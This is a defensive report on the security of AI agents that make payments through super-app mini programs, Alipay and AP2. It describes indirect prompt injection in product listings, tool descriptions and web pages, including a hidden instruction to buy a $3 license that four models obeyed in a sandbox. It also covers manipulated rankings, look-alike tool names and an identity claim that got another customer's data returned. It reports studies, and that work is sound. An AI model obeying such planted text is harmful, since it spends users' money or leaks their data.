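# Security of AI agents that make payments through third-party services

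## How an agent pays through a third-party service

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions for a user, such as finding a shop, filling in an order and starting the payment. Earlier assistants could tell someone where to buy a coffee, but an agent buys it, so a deception or misunderstanding along the way can cost the user money. In China, such agents now work inside two very large apps, Tencent's WeChat and Ant Group's Alipay, which both combine a payment system with services from many outside companies.

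Many of those services are mini programs, small third-party applications that run inside the larger app. Rui Ma, founder of the analysis platform Tech Buzz China, says in CNA's *Tencent built an empire on WeChat and gaming* (2026) that WeChat has roughly 4 million of them. A café that sells through a mini program writes its own code, sets its own prices and keeps its own order system, while WeChat runs the code and provides the means of payment. An agent that buys a coffee there therefore spends the user's money through software that the agent's developer did not write.

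A language model only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions that other software runs when the model calls them. Each tool has a declaration of its inputs and outputs. *Write Your First AI SKILL*, a tutorial from Tencent's cloud-development service CloudBase, uses a weather function as its example. The function takes a city and a number of days, and it returns a list of dates with the weather and the high and low temperatures, and a pointer to the card that displays them. If the model leaves out the city, the function returns a sentence requesting it. WeChat calls such a function an atomic interface. A skill is a folder that contains a text file of instructions for the model, a declaration of the functions, and the program code. The declaration follows MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for offering tools to a model.

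The returned sentence about the missing city is harmless, but the shop's developer wrote it, and the model receives it in the same stream of text as the user's request. Language models do not reliably distinguish text they should act on from text that only provides information. Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness with text in a page, listing or tool result that the model treats as an instruction although the user did not write it. In a coffee order, that text could be in a product description, a customer review or an error message. An attacker can do this without a password or a flaw in WeChat's code, as long as they can put text where the agent will read it.

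### A latte order, step by step

WeChat opened its agent to outside developers on June 8, 2026. Its documentation from that month, *运行机制* (roughly, "How it runs"), describes how an order for one latte passes through three pieces of software.

The client runtime is part of the WeChat app on the user's phone. It runs the shop's functions, in an environment separate from the one where mini programs ordinarily run, and it draws the cards that the user sees. The AI back end, on WeChat's side, holds the language model; it takes the user's request, loads the shop's skill and sends instructions to the client to run a function or show a card. The third-party service is the shop's own system, which creates the orders and reports on them. In the June flow the order then goes like this:

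1. The user asks for a WeStore latte with less sugar. The client passes the message to the AI back end, which loads the skill.
2. The model calls a function named confirmOrder. Despite the name, the user has confirmed nothing yet.
3. The client downloads the shop's code, runs the function and obtains the user's identity through WeChat's login call. The shop's server creates an order and returns its details.
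4. The model instructs the client to show the order, and the client draws an order card.
5. The user taps "confirm payment" on the card. The client sends this tap to the AI back end as a message.
6. The model calls a second function, payOrder.
7. The client runs it. The shop's server creates a prepayment order and returns the data that the client needs to open the WeChat Pay cashier, the screen on which the user pays.
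8. The function asks the shop's server whether the payment went through, and the client draws a card with the result.

The three roles overlap. WeChat provides the runtime, but the shop's developer writes the functions that run in it and designs the order card. A small shop may also use cloud functions instead of its own server. For example, CloudBase (2026) offers a coffee-ordering template that connects directly to cloud functions on Tencent's service and automatically receives the user's identifier. The shop is still responsible for what the functions do, wherever they run.

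Step 5 deserves close attention because a language model comes between the user's approval and the start of the payment. The user's tap on the card goes back to the model as a message, and the payment function runs only when the model calls it. The cashier comes after the model, so it is the user's last chance to stop the payment.

The client also relies on the shop's server for both the order shown on the card and the prepayment order behind the cashier, which it requests separately. The two match if the shop is honest, but WeChat's diagram contains no step that compares them. The result card in step 8 likewise relies on the payment status that the shop's server returns. This does not prove that the live system has a hole, because WeChat presents the diagram as a simplified scenario and may well run checks that it leaves out. The diagram does show where a builder would need to add such checks.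 WeChat has since changed one part of this process. According to its change log, *更新日志* (2026), from July 3, 2026, a shop can no longer start a payment inside a function that the model calls and must start it from a card or a mini program page.

The sequence can feel very short to the user. *Chinese Super App WeChat Starts Testing AI Assistant for Ordering Takeout* (Zheng, 2026) describes a test in June by a reporter for the business outlet Yicai, who used Xiaowei, the assistant through which WeChat users reach the agent. The reporter named the shop, the milk tea, the sugar content and the temperature. After about a minute, Xiaowei produced a link to the correct tea with the correct sugar content, and the reporter only had to confirm the payment. One correct order does not establish an error rate, but it shows that the user has little left to do, which means a lot depends on that confirmation.

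### Automatic and developer mode

In the latte flow, the shop has built functions for the agent, but WeChat does not require this. Coinlive, relaying a report by the outlet PANews, describes two ways a mini program can join.

In automatic mode, the platform reads the mini program's source code during review and analyzes its pages so that WeChat's AI can operate them. The shop builds nothing new. In developer mode (the documentation calls it "development mode"), the shop supplies functions, such as confirmOrder, that WeChat's AI can call once they have passed an evaluation and a review. A shop can turn on both modes at once. Joining is voluntary. Cheng (2026) reported in *WeChat opens AI ecosystem to developers* that the developer has to authorize the connection. A mini program that doesn't join keeps its existing services unchanged.

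For security, the two modes differ mainly in what the model receives as input. In developer mode, a function returns declared fields, so software can find the price in its own field and check it there. The agent can also call only the functions that the shop has declared, which limits what it can do. However, the shop writes both the declarations and the instructions, and a function's description may not match what its code does. In automatic mode, the agent works on pages designed for people, where the price may appear beside an advertisement, a pre-ticked extra and a stranger's review. The platform can learn something about what each button does by reading the source code, but the code doesn't show text that arrives later from the shop's server, as listings and reviews usually do.

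It is not clear which mode handles most orders. The commentator 卫夕指北, in *微信6年来最大改版*, spent a day using Xiaowei in June and found that it often worked by reading the screen, although the developer documentation had led him to expect cards inside the conversation. For a cinema booking, he still had to open the mini program himself to complete the last step. This is one person's impression from the first days of a test, and more shops may have built functions since, but it is a reason not to treat the latte diagram as the typical case. Because a shop can enable both modes, an assessor has to check which one each order used.

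### Alipay, phone assistants and the open web

Alipay's agent, "Ah Bao", works similarly, with one company running the app and the payment system while outside firms provide the services. Global Times reported in June 2026 that users could reach more than 10,000 services by conversing with it. In the paper's example, a driver says that the car's battery is low, and the agent lists nearby charging stations with their distance, free slots and prices. The driver selects one, parks there and taps "Charge". As in the latte order, the agent narrows the choice and a person makes the final tap. Alipay has gone further in making agent payments a separate product, with an "AI Wallet" where users can oversee their agents' spending. Alipay AI Pay, its payment product for agents, also works outside the Alipay app, on smart glasses and in other companies' applications.

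ByteDance's Doubao assistant instead works at the level of the phone. According to Global Times' *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*, the consumer version of September 2026 can carry out tasks across several apps through simulated taps and supported tools, though ByteDance still offers this function only as a beta. When asked for a car to the office, the assistant can confirm the usual address, choose a type of vehicle and start the order. This resembles WeChat's automatic mode, but WeChat reviews the mini programs that its agent operates and also runs the cashier. A phone assistant tapping through a ride-hailing app may have neither the app's source code nor control over the payment screen.

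An agent that shops on the open web has even fewer safeguards. It opens a shop's site in a browser, reads the page and fills in the checkout form, perhaps with the user's card details. Anyone can put up such a site, and no single company has approved the shop, hosts its code, knows the customer and moves the money. Those assurances have to come from elsewhere. One proposal is to attach signed authorizations to the purchase, as in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025. Super apps are the more favorable case because a platform such as WeChat can remove a shop, quickly change the rules for payment calls and look up both sides of a disputed order, though it may not use these powers well.

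### Availability and scale

Xiaowei was still in limited testing in early December 2026. Tencent released it to a small number of users on June 22, and Stanciuc (2026), in *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout*, reported a target of full public release in the third quarter, but the quarter ended without one. Tencent's results of November 18, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), reported that the company had widened the staged test and connected Xiaowei more closely to mini programs and WeChat's own shops. ITHome's *微信鸿蒙版 App 获 8.0.24.45 邀测升级，朋友圈图片灰度支持「问小微」功能等* (2026) shows that on December 2 the list of new features in WeChat for HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system, still included one that works only for accounts admitted to the test.

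Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told investors in November that Xiaowei's limited test had 30 million daily users and was still expanding, according to ITHome's *腾讯大幅削减元宝投入* (2026). That is about 2 percent of the 1,449 million monthly accounts that WeChat and its mainland edition had at the end of September, though comparing daily users with monthly accounts understates the share. The 30 million also includes people who only asked for a summary of an article, so it is not a count of buyers. TMTPost's *腾讯刘炽平谈“小微”* (2026) reports that Lau also said Xiaowei needs more connections to services before it can do all that he hopes. He said it runs on a small model because Tencent means to offer it to every WeChat user and has to keep the cost down. An assessor should therefore test the model Xiaowei uses, since results for the strongest model on the market may not apply to it.

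Alipay says that its AI Pay service passed 100 million users in February 2026 and had recorded 300 million transactions by late May (FashionUnited, *Alipay introduces artificial intelligence payment infrastructure*, 2026). That is at most about three transactions per user on average, which looks more like trial than habitual use. The total includes purchases in retail mini programs, through smart glasses and on development platforms, so the number of orders in which an agent chose the shop or the goods could be much smaller. Ah Bao itself opened in June by invitation only, with general access to follow gradually.

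Demand is uncertain too. Fu Weigang, head of the SIFL Institute, told Cheng that users "still have reservations about allowing AI to make decisions on their behalf". Because these services are all new, a low number of reported losses would be weak evidence that they are safe.

### Fraud, error and the unwanted purchase

The latte order can go wrong in three ways that call for different defenses.

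In a fraud, the money goes to a cheat. A mini program might copy WeStore's name and logo, take 30 yuan and never make a coffee. Or the card might show the right shop while the payee, the party that receives the money, is someone else. Planted text in a listing could steer the agent toward either. A fraudulent payment is unauthorized if the user did not approve it, for instance because a thief had control of the account. It is induced if the user or the agent was deceived into approving it. As long as the user still has to get through the cashier, most fraud in a flow like WeChat's will probably be induced, which is a problem for the victim because the records will show a genuine approval.

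An agent can place the wrong order even when no one is trying to cheat. It might order ten lattes instead of one, choose full sugar when the user didn't want it, or send the order to the branch beside the office when the user is at home. The cause may be the model, an out-of-date price from the shop's function, or an ambiguous request. Letting the agent make more of the choices creates more opportunities for error. KFC China's integration, for example, takes orders in ordinary language and identifies nearby restaurants automatically, so customers who once picked a branch from a list now have to notice if the software picks the wrong one.

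An unwanted purchase is one the user never wanted, even though every detail is correct. For example, the agent may order a latte with less sugar from the near branch of an honest shop and pay exactly the amount on the card, when the user had only asked what a latte costs or was thinking aloud. Speech may make this more common, because a passing remark is easier to mistake for an order than a typed sentence, and 卫夕指北 noted that Xiaowei takes voice input by default. A paid membership that the agent accepted to get a discount on the coffee is also an unwanted purchase, provided that nobody concealed it.

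A check that catches one of these problems can miss another. Verifying the payee detects the false WeStore but doesn't stop an order for ten lattes. Comparing the order with the payment catches a changed amount but not an unwanted latte, because all the records match and only the user knows that the purchase was unwanted.

Some cases are also borderline. Suppose a line in WeStore's listing leads the agent to choose the largest cup with an extra shot. The card shows this accurately, the user taps without reading it, and a real shop delivers the drink. If WeStore wrote the line to manipulate the model, this is an induced payment and the shop is the cheat. If the line was ordinary sales copy that the model interpreted too literally, it is an error. The payment record looks the same in both cases, so only the text the agent read before ordering can help distinguish them.

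## Checking and isolating third-party services

Before an agent buys anything from a third-party service, someone should decide whether the agent may use that service. Tencent decides for mini programs on WeChat. On the open web, the agent's developer decides, if anyone does. Checking and isolating a service takes six steps: verify who operates it, review its code and the text it gives the model, grant it as few functions as possible, fix its identity so that nothing else can impersonate it, review it again after each change, and keep a way to remove it quickly. Much of the evidence on how these steps fail comes from mini programs opened by people rather than by agents.

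### Malicious mini programs on WeChat

In *Understanding Miniapp Malware*, Yang, Zhang and Lin (2025) assembled what they describe as the first dataset of malicious mini programs. They spent more than two years collecting 4,595,680 mini programs from WeChat's store, finishing in June 2022. By the end of that year, they had queried the store again and found that 360,467 of the programs were gone. They searched the code of these delisted programs for signs that a developer could change a program's behavior after WeChat had reviewed it, and found such signs in 19,905 programs, about 0.4 percent of the whole collection.

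The count leaves out malware that was still in the store at the end of 2022 and malware whose developers didn't try to evade the review. It may also include harmless programs, since a shop can disappear because its owner closed it. The researchers checked 500 of the 19,905 by hand and found 13 false alarms, ten of which were programs with a function named "evaluate" that let customers rate a purchase. This check covered only the signs of evasion, so it doesn't show how many of the programs had cheated anyone.

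Of the 500 mini programs, 466 showed signs of containing an interpreter, which is software that runs text as program code. An interpreter lets the developer send a mini program new instructions after WeChat has approved it. WeChat blocks the standard JavaScript function for running text as code, and in July 2022 it banned a list of libraries that serve the same purpose, but some developers disguise such a library or write their own. The other 34 showed signs of a simpler method, in which the program chooses which page to show based on a value it fetches from the developer's server. One program was set up to show reviewers a list of foods with their calories. Once the developer changed the value, it opened an outside web page with a game that sold in-game purchases.

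Few of the harms resemble a stolen payment. A keyword search, which the researchers do not claim is complete, found pyramid selling in 5,040 programs, ways around WeChat's permission system for personal data in 4,360, and promises of easy earnings in 4,105. In a typical earnings scheme, the user shares the program with friends for a small reward, but the withdrawal button leads to a blank page. No category covers payments to the wrong payee. The researchers also left out intellectual property violations because they could not reliably measure how closely one program copies another, so a fake WeStore would not have its own category. The figures do not include malicious skills because WeChat did not yet have skills in 2022.

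### Forged payment messages

A legitimate mini program can also be vulnerable. Yang, Zhang and Lin's *Cross Miniapp Request Forgery* (2022) examines messages sent between mini programs. For example, a shop may hand the payment to a separate payment program and ship the goods once that program reports success. WeChat attaches the sender's identifier to the message. An attacker can't forge that identifier, but the shop's code has to check it. If the shop skips the check, a buyer can start an order, abandon the payment and send a "success" message from their own mini program.

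Store review doesn't stop this attack because the attacker doesn't have to publish anything. At the time of the study, WeChat let developers test unpublished mini programs against live ones.

To measure how common the flaw was, the researchers wrote a scanner that finds places in a program's code where it uses an incoming message without checking the sender's identifier. Of 2,571,490 WeChat mini programs, 52,394 exchanged messages with others, and 50,281 of those (96 percent) lacked the check. On Baidu, the figure was 493 of 494. The scanner counted a program as vulnerable if it had even one unchecked path. The researchers estimate that 55 percent of the vulnerable WeChat programs could suffer direct consequences, such as leaked data or goods taken without payment, but they inferred this from sensitive functions in the code and did not attack each program. *MiniCAT* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues,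 2024) later studied a related forgery between pages of mini programs.

In the free-goods attack, the shop bears the loss. When an agent is paying, a forged message could also hurt the user, because the agent might pay twice if it is falsely told that the payment failed. Both the shop and the agent should therefore get the result directly from the payment system.

### When an agent opens the service

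A developer can change a value on their server to alter what an agent sees as easily as what a person sees. This may even be easier to exploit against agents, because in developer mode WeChat's AI calls functions that people browsing the ordinary pages don't use. A malicious server can probably recognize an agent's requests and answer them differently, and a reviewer who only taps through the pages wouldn't see those answers.

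Methods that malware uses to steal data from people can also work on agents. Some malware collects phone numbers through an ordinary text box, so that WeChat's permission dialog never appears. An agent that already has the user's number may enter it simply because the form has a box for it. Yang and colleagues also point out in the malware study that once a user has let a mini program read the phone's location, the program can read it again at every launch, even if another mini program opened it. An agent that opens ten shops to compare prices therefore gives each shop that already has this permission another chance to read the location.

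The way malware spreads applies less to agents. Many of the programs relied on people sharing links in group chats, often for a reward, but an agent doesn't need a shared link to find a service. It is more likely to choose services by their names and descriptions, so attackers will probably focus on those.

The researchers suggest that platforms watch for unusual behavior, such as users who stay far longer than normal on a single web page. Agents don't spend time on a page the way people do, so platforms would need to define normal behavior separately for agents.

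### Verifying the operator

Checking a company's registration and linking it to a payee account deters shops set up to be abandoned and leaves someone to pursue after a fraud. WeChat already had a version of this in 2022. According to Yang and colleagues, only companies that had submitted a business license could use its payment function.

How strict the check is depends on the category the developer declares. Almost none of the subcategories under "tools" required a certificate, and Yang and colleagues found the malware concentrated there, although shopping was the largest category overall. The developer of the calorie program registered it as an information tool, then used a web page to add a game with purchases. An agent platform can narrow this gap by letting only services in a verified commercial category take payments, and by keeping the agent off outside web pages embedded in mini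 programs.

A license also doesn't show that the company still controls its service. Each mini program has a secret key that its server uses to identify itself to WeChat. *Measuring the Leakage and Exploitability of Authentication Secrets in Super-apps* (2023) found that 36,425 WeChat mini programs, 32.8 percent of those examined, leaked their secret keys in the code that runs on users' phones. Even without a WeChat account, an outsider could use a leaked key to send phishing links to the shop's users or read sensitive data. *Mini-Programs, Mega-Problems* (2026) documents mistakes that honest operators make with OAuth, a common standard for customer logins. A licensed company can also give its shop a name and logo similar to WeStore's, so the reviewer has to compare them with those of existing shops.

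### Reviewing code and descriptions

Code review can catch a banned interpreter, hidden data collection or a payment call where none belongs. When a server controls which branch of a program runs, Yang and colleagues suggest that the platform force the program to run both during the review. This would expose the game hidden behind the calorie list, unless the developer left the web page blank until the review ended.

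With a skill, the reviewer also has to read the function declarations, the instruction file and the messages that the functions return with their results. Tencent Cloud's developer tutorial *用微信云开发,将你的小程序快速接入微信 AI 生态* (2026) recommends writing these messages as a fact followed by an instruction. For instance, a function that adds an item to a to-do list returns a sentence telling the model to show the updated list. Legitimate skills therefore routinely give the model instructions, so a reviewer can't reject a skill just because it contains them.

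A hostile tool description might describe a coffee function accurately, then tell the model to always prefer this shop or to pass along the user's phone number. The model can read the description as soon as it loads the skill, so the text may take effect even if the agent never calls the function. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of AP2, notes that such descriptions persist and carry a lot of weight as instructions. A reviewer can compare each description with the code and reject any mention of other shops, spending limits or the user's confirmation, which a coffee function's description doesn't need. This review doesn't catch hostile text that arrives later in a listing or a result.

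The reviewer should also check how a function handles inputs from the model. Tencent Cloud warns developers not to trust these inputs. In its example, the server checks that a to-do item belongs to the user before marking it as done. A shop needs the same check for order numbers, or a model that supplies the wrong number could cancel another customer's order.

WeChat has had little time to learn how people abuse skills. When the tutorial appeared in June 2026, developers could not yet submit skills for code review.

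### Granting the fewest functions

WeChat's *API 支持列表* (roughly, "List of supported APIs") lists what a shop's code may use when an agent is involved. The functions that the model calls can request the user's phone number, location and delivery address, start face verification, connect to Bluetooth devices and contact outside servers. The cards that display results can use far fewer APIs. For instance, they can't request the phone number or the address, and they need an extra declaration before they can log the user in or send network requests. The list, which is undated, marks payment as available to functions but not to cards. The rule in force since July 3 is the reverse, so a builder should test what the app permits.

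A latte shop needs login, a connection to its server, a branch or delivery address, and payment. It doesn't need face verification or Bluetooth. If the shop doesn't have access to those functions, an attacker who takes it over can't use them, which limits the damage. The attacker can still overcharge customers through the payment function, which the shop needs.

The platform also has to keep the services apart, but this isolation has known gaps. *Demystifying Cookie Sharing Risks in WebView-based Mobile App-in-app Ecosystems* shows that on WeChat, Alipay, TikTok and Baidu, a mini program with access to user data could pass it to one without access through shared cookies, which are small pieces of data that web pages store. Yang and colleagues found 18 mini programs in their malware sample that sent phone numbers to other mini programs while redirecting the user.

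An agent can carry data from one shop to another. For example, the model may read a phone number in one shop's result and repeat it in the next shop's order form. Isolating the shops' code doesn't prevent this, so the builder has to give the model a fresh context for each shop or filter the data that passes between shops.

### Look-alike tools and confused roles

An agent connected to several tool servers must determine which one should answer a call. If it chooses by name alone, a company can register a similar name and receive calls meant for someone else. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated this on a testbed they built because no complete public AP2 deployment was available.

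In one scenario, a camera store and its largest competitor use the same payments platform. The shopping agents, the stores' agents and the credentials provider, which issues payment tokens, all reach their tools through one shared layer. The competitor runs a tool server there, as merchants ordinarily may, and registers a tool named "checkout.quote_v2" next to the genuine "checkout.quote". Some price requests then go to the competitor's server. It returns correct prices, so nothing looks wrong, but each request gives the competitor the live transaction number, the cart number, the amounts and a reference to the customer's payment credentials.

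With the transaction number, the competitor can call the credentials provider's own tools, which no merchant should be able to use. The provider answers because it checks only that the call arrived over a legitimate connection, not that the caller has the right role. The attack needs both the look-alike name and this missing check, because the name gets the competitor information but no authority, and calling the provider achieves nothing important without a live transaction number. The records identify only the platform, so an investigator can't tell afterward which server answered or who made the call.

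The remedy is to establish the identity of both the server and the caller. The agent binds each tool to one server for the whole session and rejects colliding names. Each caller signs its calls with its identity, its role and the transaction number, and the provider authorizes calls based on that signature instead of the connection. For its reserved tools, the provider also requires a token valid only for that caller and transaction.

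Even with these measures, the correct server can still provide false information, such as a wrong price, and someone has to identify that server before the agent binds a tool to it. The demonstration also doesn't show how often real platforms allow such name collisions. WeChat may already avoid them because each skill belongs to a particular mini program.

### The seller behind a marketplace

Sometimes the agent correctly verifies the identity of the wrong party. Suppose the user orders the latte through a delivery mini program that lists hundreds of cafés. The agent deals with the marketplace, but a café that nobody has checked may set the price and make the coffee. Aviv and colleagues describe the same problem in AP2, where a marketplace can appear as a single merchant while the sellers behind it control the item, the price, the delivery and the facts in a dispute. The user's signed approval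 is valid, but it names the marketplace rather than the sellers.

Verifying the marketplace stops a fake marketplace but not a dishonest seller on a real one. A platform could require the marketplace to verify its sellers, return the seller's identity as a separate field in each order, and request approval again if it changes the seller afterward. The marketplace would still fill in that field itself, so the platform also needs a contract that makes the marketplace responsible for false entries.

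### Reviewing again after a change

An approval covers the version that the reviewer saw. To stop a shop from silently updating its service afterwards, the platform can compute a hash (a short fingerprint that changes with any alteration) of the approved code, function declarations and instruction text, and refuse to run anything with a different hash. WeChat's client already downloads the shop's code before running it, so it could compare the hashes then.

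Prompts need checking as much as code does. In another demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a release that changed only a prompt weakened the rule for when an agent had to flag a purchase that went beyond the user's request. They recommend treating prompts, thresholds and tool permissions as versioned parts of a release, and rejecting any prompt that doesn't belong to an approved release. An attacker can also redirect the connection to a different server partway through a session without breaking AP2's rules, because the protocol does not tie a tool server's identity to the session. Binding tools for the length of the session, as in the camera store example, also defends against this, provided that the agent verifies the server's identity and not just its address.

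A hash doesn't cover the shop's own server, where the developer of the calorie program made the switch. The platform therefore has to keep making test purchases on the live service at irregular times, through both the ordinary pages and the agent, from accounts that the shop can't recognize as the reviewer's. With millions of mini programs, it can't fully review every new menu, so it will probably have to reserve full reviews for changes to the payee, the payment calls or the instruction text. Outside researchers can't yet make up for the missing reviews. *MiniZoo* (2026), a shared collection of mini program packages, leaves collecting successive versions of the same program to future work.

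### Removing a service quickly

Quick removal limits how many people a bad service can reach, but someone has to notice the problem first. Platforms rely partly on users' reports, and some malware interferes with those. *Real or Rogue?* (2026) identified 3,587 malicious mini programs, in a collection of over 4 million, with fake reporting pages that imitate the official one and discard or redirect complaints. An agent asked to report a shop could press the fake button just as a person could, so the report button should be in the agent's own interface, where the shop can't control it.

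Some developers register malicious programs in batches so that they lose little when the platform removes one. The platform should suspend the developer's other programs and payee accounts at the same time.

When an agent platform delists a shop, it also has to disable copies of the shop's skill on users' phones, end sessions in progress and deactivate cards already in the chat, because the cards' buttons may still work. WeChat provides a call that makes old cards expire, but it is meant for the shop's own code, and a malicious shop has no reason to use it. These measures do not return money that users have already paid.

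### Platform review or an open registry

In an open registry, anyone can publish a tool, and the agent's developer or user decides whether to trust it. The consequences can be severe when the tool has access to money. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that connects a language model to a cryptocurrency wallet through plug-ins. The model may control the wallet's keys directly, and a malicious plug-in could then drain the wallet without going through a cashier screen. One defense the paper proposes is tool provenance, a record of where each tool came from. This record helps trace a bad tool to its publisher but doesn't help detect one.

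Finding the right service is also harder without a central store. AP2 agents can find one another through small files containing each agent's identity, address and capabilities. According to Aviv and colleagues, the specification leaves these files unsigned, so an attacker can alter them at the source, in transit or in a stored copy.

A platform can inspect shops' code, withhold payment access and remove a shop. These powers are a strong reason to prefer platform review for an agent that spends money, even though WeChat's review let through thousands of programs that could change afterward. The drawback is that one company decides who may sell through the agent and must see the shops' code to decide.

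Developers have some reason to hesitate about that, especially in automatic mode, which depends on WeChat reading the source code. The code may reveal how the business works to a company that has its own shopping services, and many mini programs have had secret keys in their code. But the malware researchers could download millions of mini program packages from outside, so the code was hardly confidential. A shop can keep its keys, pricing rules and customer data on its own server, where the reviewer can't see them. A malicious shop can hide its switch there too, so the platform can't rely on reading code and has to test the live service as well.

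Builders who still want tools from an open registry can do part of the platform's job themselves. They can approve a short list of tools by hand, pin each tool to a specific version, and keep payment credentials where no tool can read them.

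## Keeping outside text from steering the purchase

A shop that has passed review can still send an agent new text with every order, and that text can change what the agent buys or whom it pays. A sentence in a listing can move an overpriced latte to the top of the agent's choices. A web page can include a claim that the agent must buy a license to continue, along with the account to pay. A tool result can supply a different price or payee just as the agent fills in the payment call. Hostile tool descriptions work the same way, except that the model reads them earlier.

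Signing an order doesn't correct a choice the agent was manipulated into making. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved certain data and that nobody has changed the data since. If the agent has already picked the wrong latte, the signature only protects that choice from alteration. According to AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, the merchant's signature ensures the integrity of an offer, but that signature is also genuine when the merchant wrote the manipulative text. The user may still refuse the order, but they usually see only the product the agent chose and not the better ones it passed over.

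### Manipulated rankings in an AP2 prototype

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested whether AP2's signed authorizations, called mandates, protect the choice of product. They built a working AP2 shopping system with four agents representing the shopper, merchant, payment processor and credentials provider, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran each condition ten times with synthetic data, always requesting a new pair of basketball shoes for outdoor use.

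In the Branded Whisper attack, a dishonest merchant controls a product description but has no access to signatures, credentials or payment systems. The researchers hid an instruction in the description to rank that product first. Without the instruction, no irrelevant product came first in ten trials. With it, the merchant's product came first in all ten, and the mandates stayed valid throughout. In six of those trials, the ranking clearly contradicted what the user wanted, such as a preferred brand. In the other four, the product partly matched the request, so the effect of the instruction is harder to isolate.

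The experiment measured rankings, not completed payments. The prototype followed the version of AP2 in which the user is present and approves both the cart and the payment, so a real user could still have rejected the purchase. Ten trials of one request on one model can't establish a precise success rate, since a true rate of about 70 percent could plausibly produce ten successes in a row. But they do show that a merchant can steer this model with only a product description.

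In the Vault Whisper attack, a malicious user types instructions meant to extract other customers' data. In two of ten trials, the system accepted the identity the attacker claimed and returned another account's data without checking again. In three more, it partly attempted to do so. The credentials provider should take the account from the login session and ignore any identity that appears in the conversation, since better instructions to the model are a weak remedy.

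### Injected commands and ordinary persuasion

An agent has no reason to follow a command in a product listing, such as "Always rank this product first." But it may reasonably give weight to a claim such as "Rated 4.9 by 50,000 customers," as a sensible shopper would. A filter that looks for commands won't catch false claims, because they look the same as true ones. Catching them requires checking against a record that the shop doesn't control.

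In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) compared manipulative claims with injected commands in a simulated market built mostly by Microsoft researchers. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid with simulated money. Some businesses' descriptions contained fake credentials, invented reviews, frightening claims about competitors or one of two injected commands. The stronger command posed as an emergency notice about disease outbreaks and fraud at rival businesses. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

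The results depended heavily on the model. The tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although the emergency notice had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, injected commands often sent every payment to the manipulative business. Fake credentials and invented reviews also won it more payments from the two open models.

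Sellers could gain an advantage without any manipulative text. Every model chose the first offer it received in 60 to 100 percent of cases, so a dishonest seller may profit by answering fast. Customers' total benefit also fell when the number of search results rose from three to one hundred, by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. An attacker might exploit this by flooding a marketplace with listings, though the study didn't test that.

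Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured how much each part of a listing matters. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose one of eight products on a mock shop page. For each of eight product categories, the researchers generated 500 pages on which they randomly varied the positions, labels, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They then estimated a score *U* for each product, so that the probability of choosing product *j* is

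P(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / [exp(*U*₁) + … + exp(*U*₈)].

In this formula, raising a product's score multiplies its odds of being chosen. For Claude Sonnet 4, one additional star adds 4.913 to the score, so a tenth of a star multiplies the odds by exp(0.4913), or about 1.63. If the agent would otherwise choose a product 10 percent of the time (odds of 1 to 9), that tenth of a star raises the figure to 15.4 percent. The table shows what other changes do to a product that starts at 10 percent.

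| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 star higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Only X Remaining" label | no clear effect | no clear effect | lower |

Ratings and endorsements helped sellers in this experiment, but claims of scarcity, a familiar trick on human shoppers, did not. The researchers varied the ratings and endorsements at random, so neither carried any information about quality. A platform should therefore take ratings and labels from its own records and stop shops from imitating them in their descriptions.

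Even honest sales copy can change which product an agent buys. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite product descriptions without inventing features, and compared 200 trials before each rewrite with 200 after. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but the share of trials in which the agent chose the product rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. The largest gain was 23.6 points. Telling the agent to ignore a product's position on the page barely helped. Adding an instruction to prioritize price made it more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, so an agent does better when its instructions state what the user cares about.

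These are all 2025 models, and an update can change such preferences. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favoring the bottom row of the page to favoring the top.

### Attempted and completed payments

Attackers have begun planting such text on real websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 report by the security company Zscaler, describes two campaigns.

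In the first campaign, a website posed as the documentation for a Python software library. Its operator filled the page with keywords so that an agent looking for help with a coding problem would find it. Outside the visible part of the page, the operator placed text instructing the agent to fix an error by buying a $3 license. The operator repeated this instruction in JSON-LD, a structured format that describes a page to search engines, and included a card payment link. The site could also start a transfer of about 0.0012 ether to the operator's cryptocurrency wallet and then display a fake access key. SC Media reports that the researchers linked the operator to ten code repositories tied to malicious sites, which used pretexts such as settling a copyright dispute or downloading a market analysis.

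Zscaler tested the trick by building an agent with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit, then running it with 26 models in a sandbox that held no real money. Four models made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Zscaler documents no completed payment by an agent outside that test. The attacker's wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler suggests that these came from earlier attacks. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), claims that the campaigns caused unauthorized payments and financial losses, but Zscaler's report doesn't support that claim.

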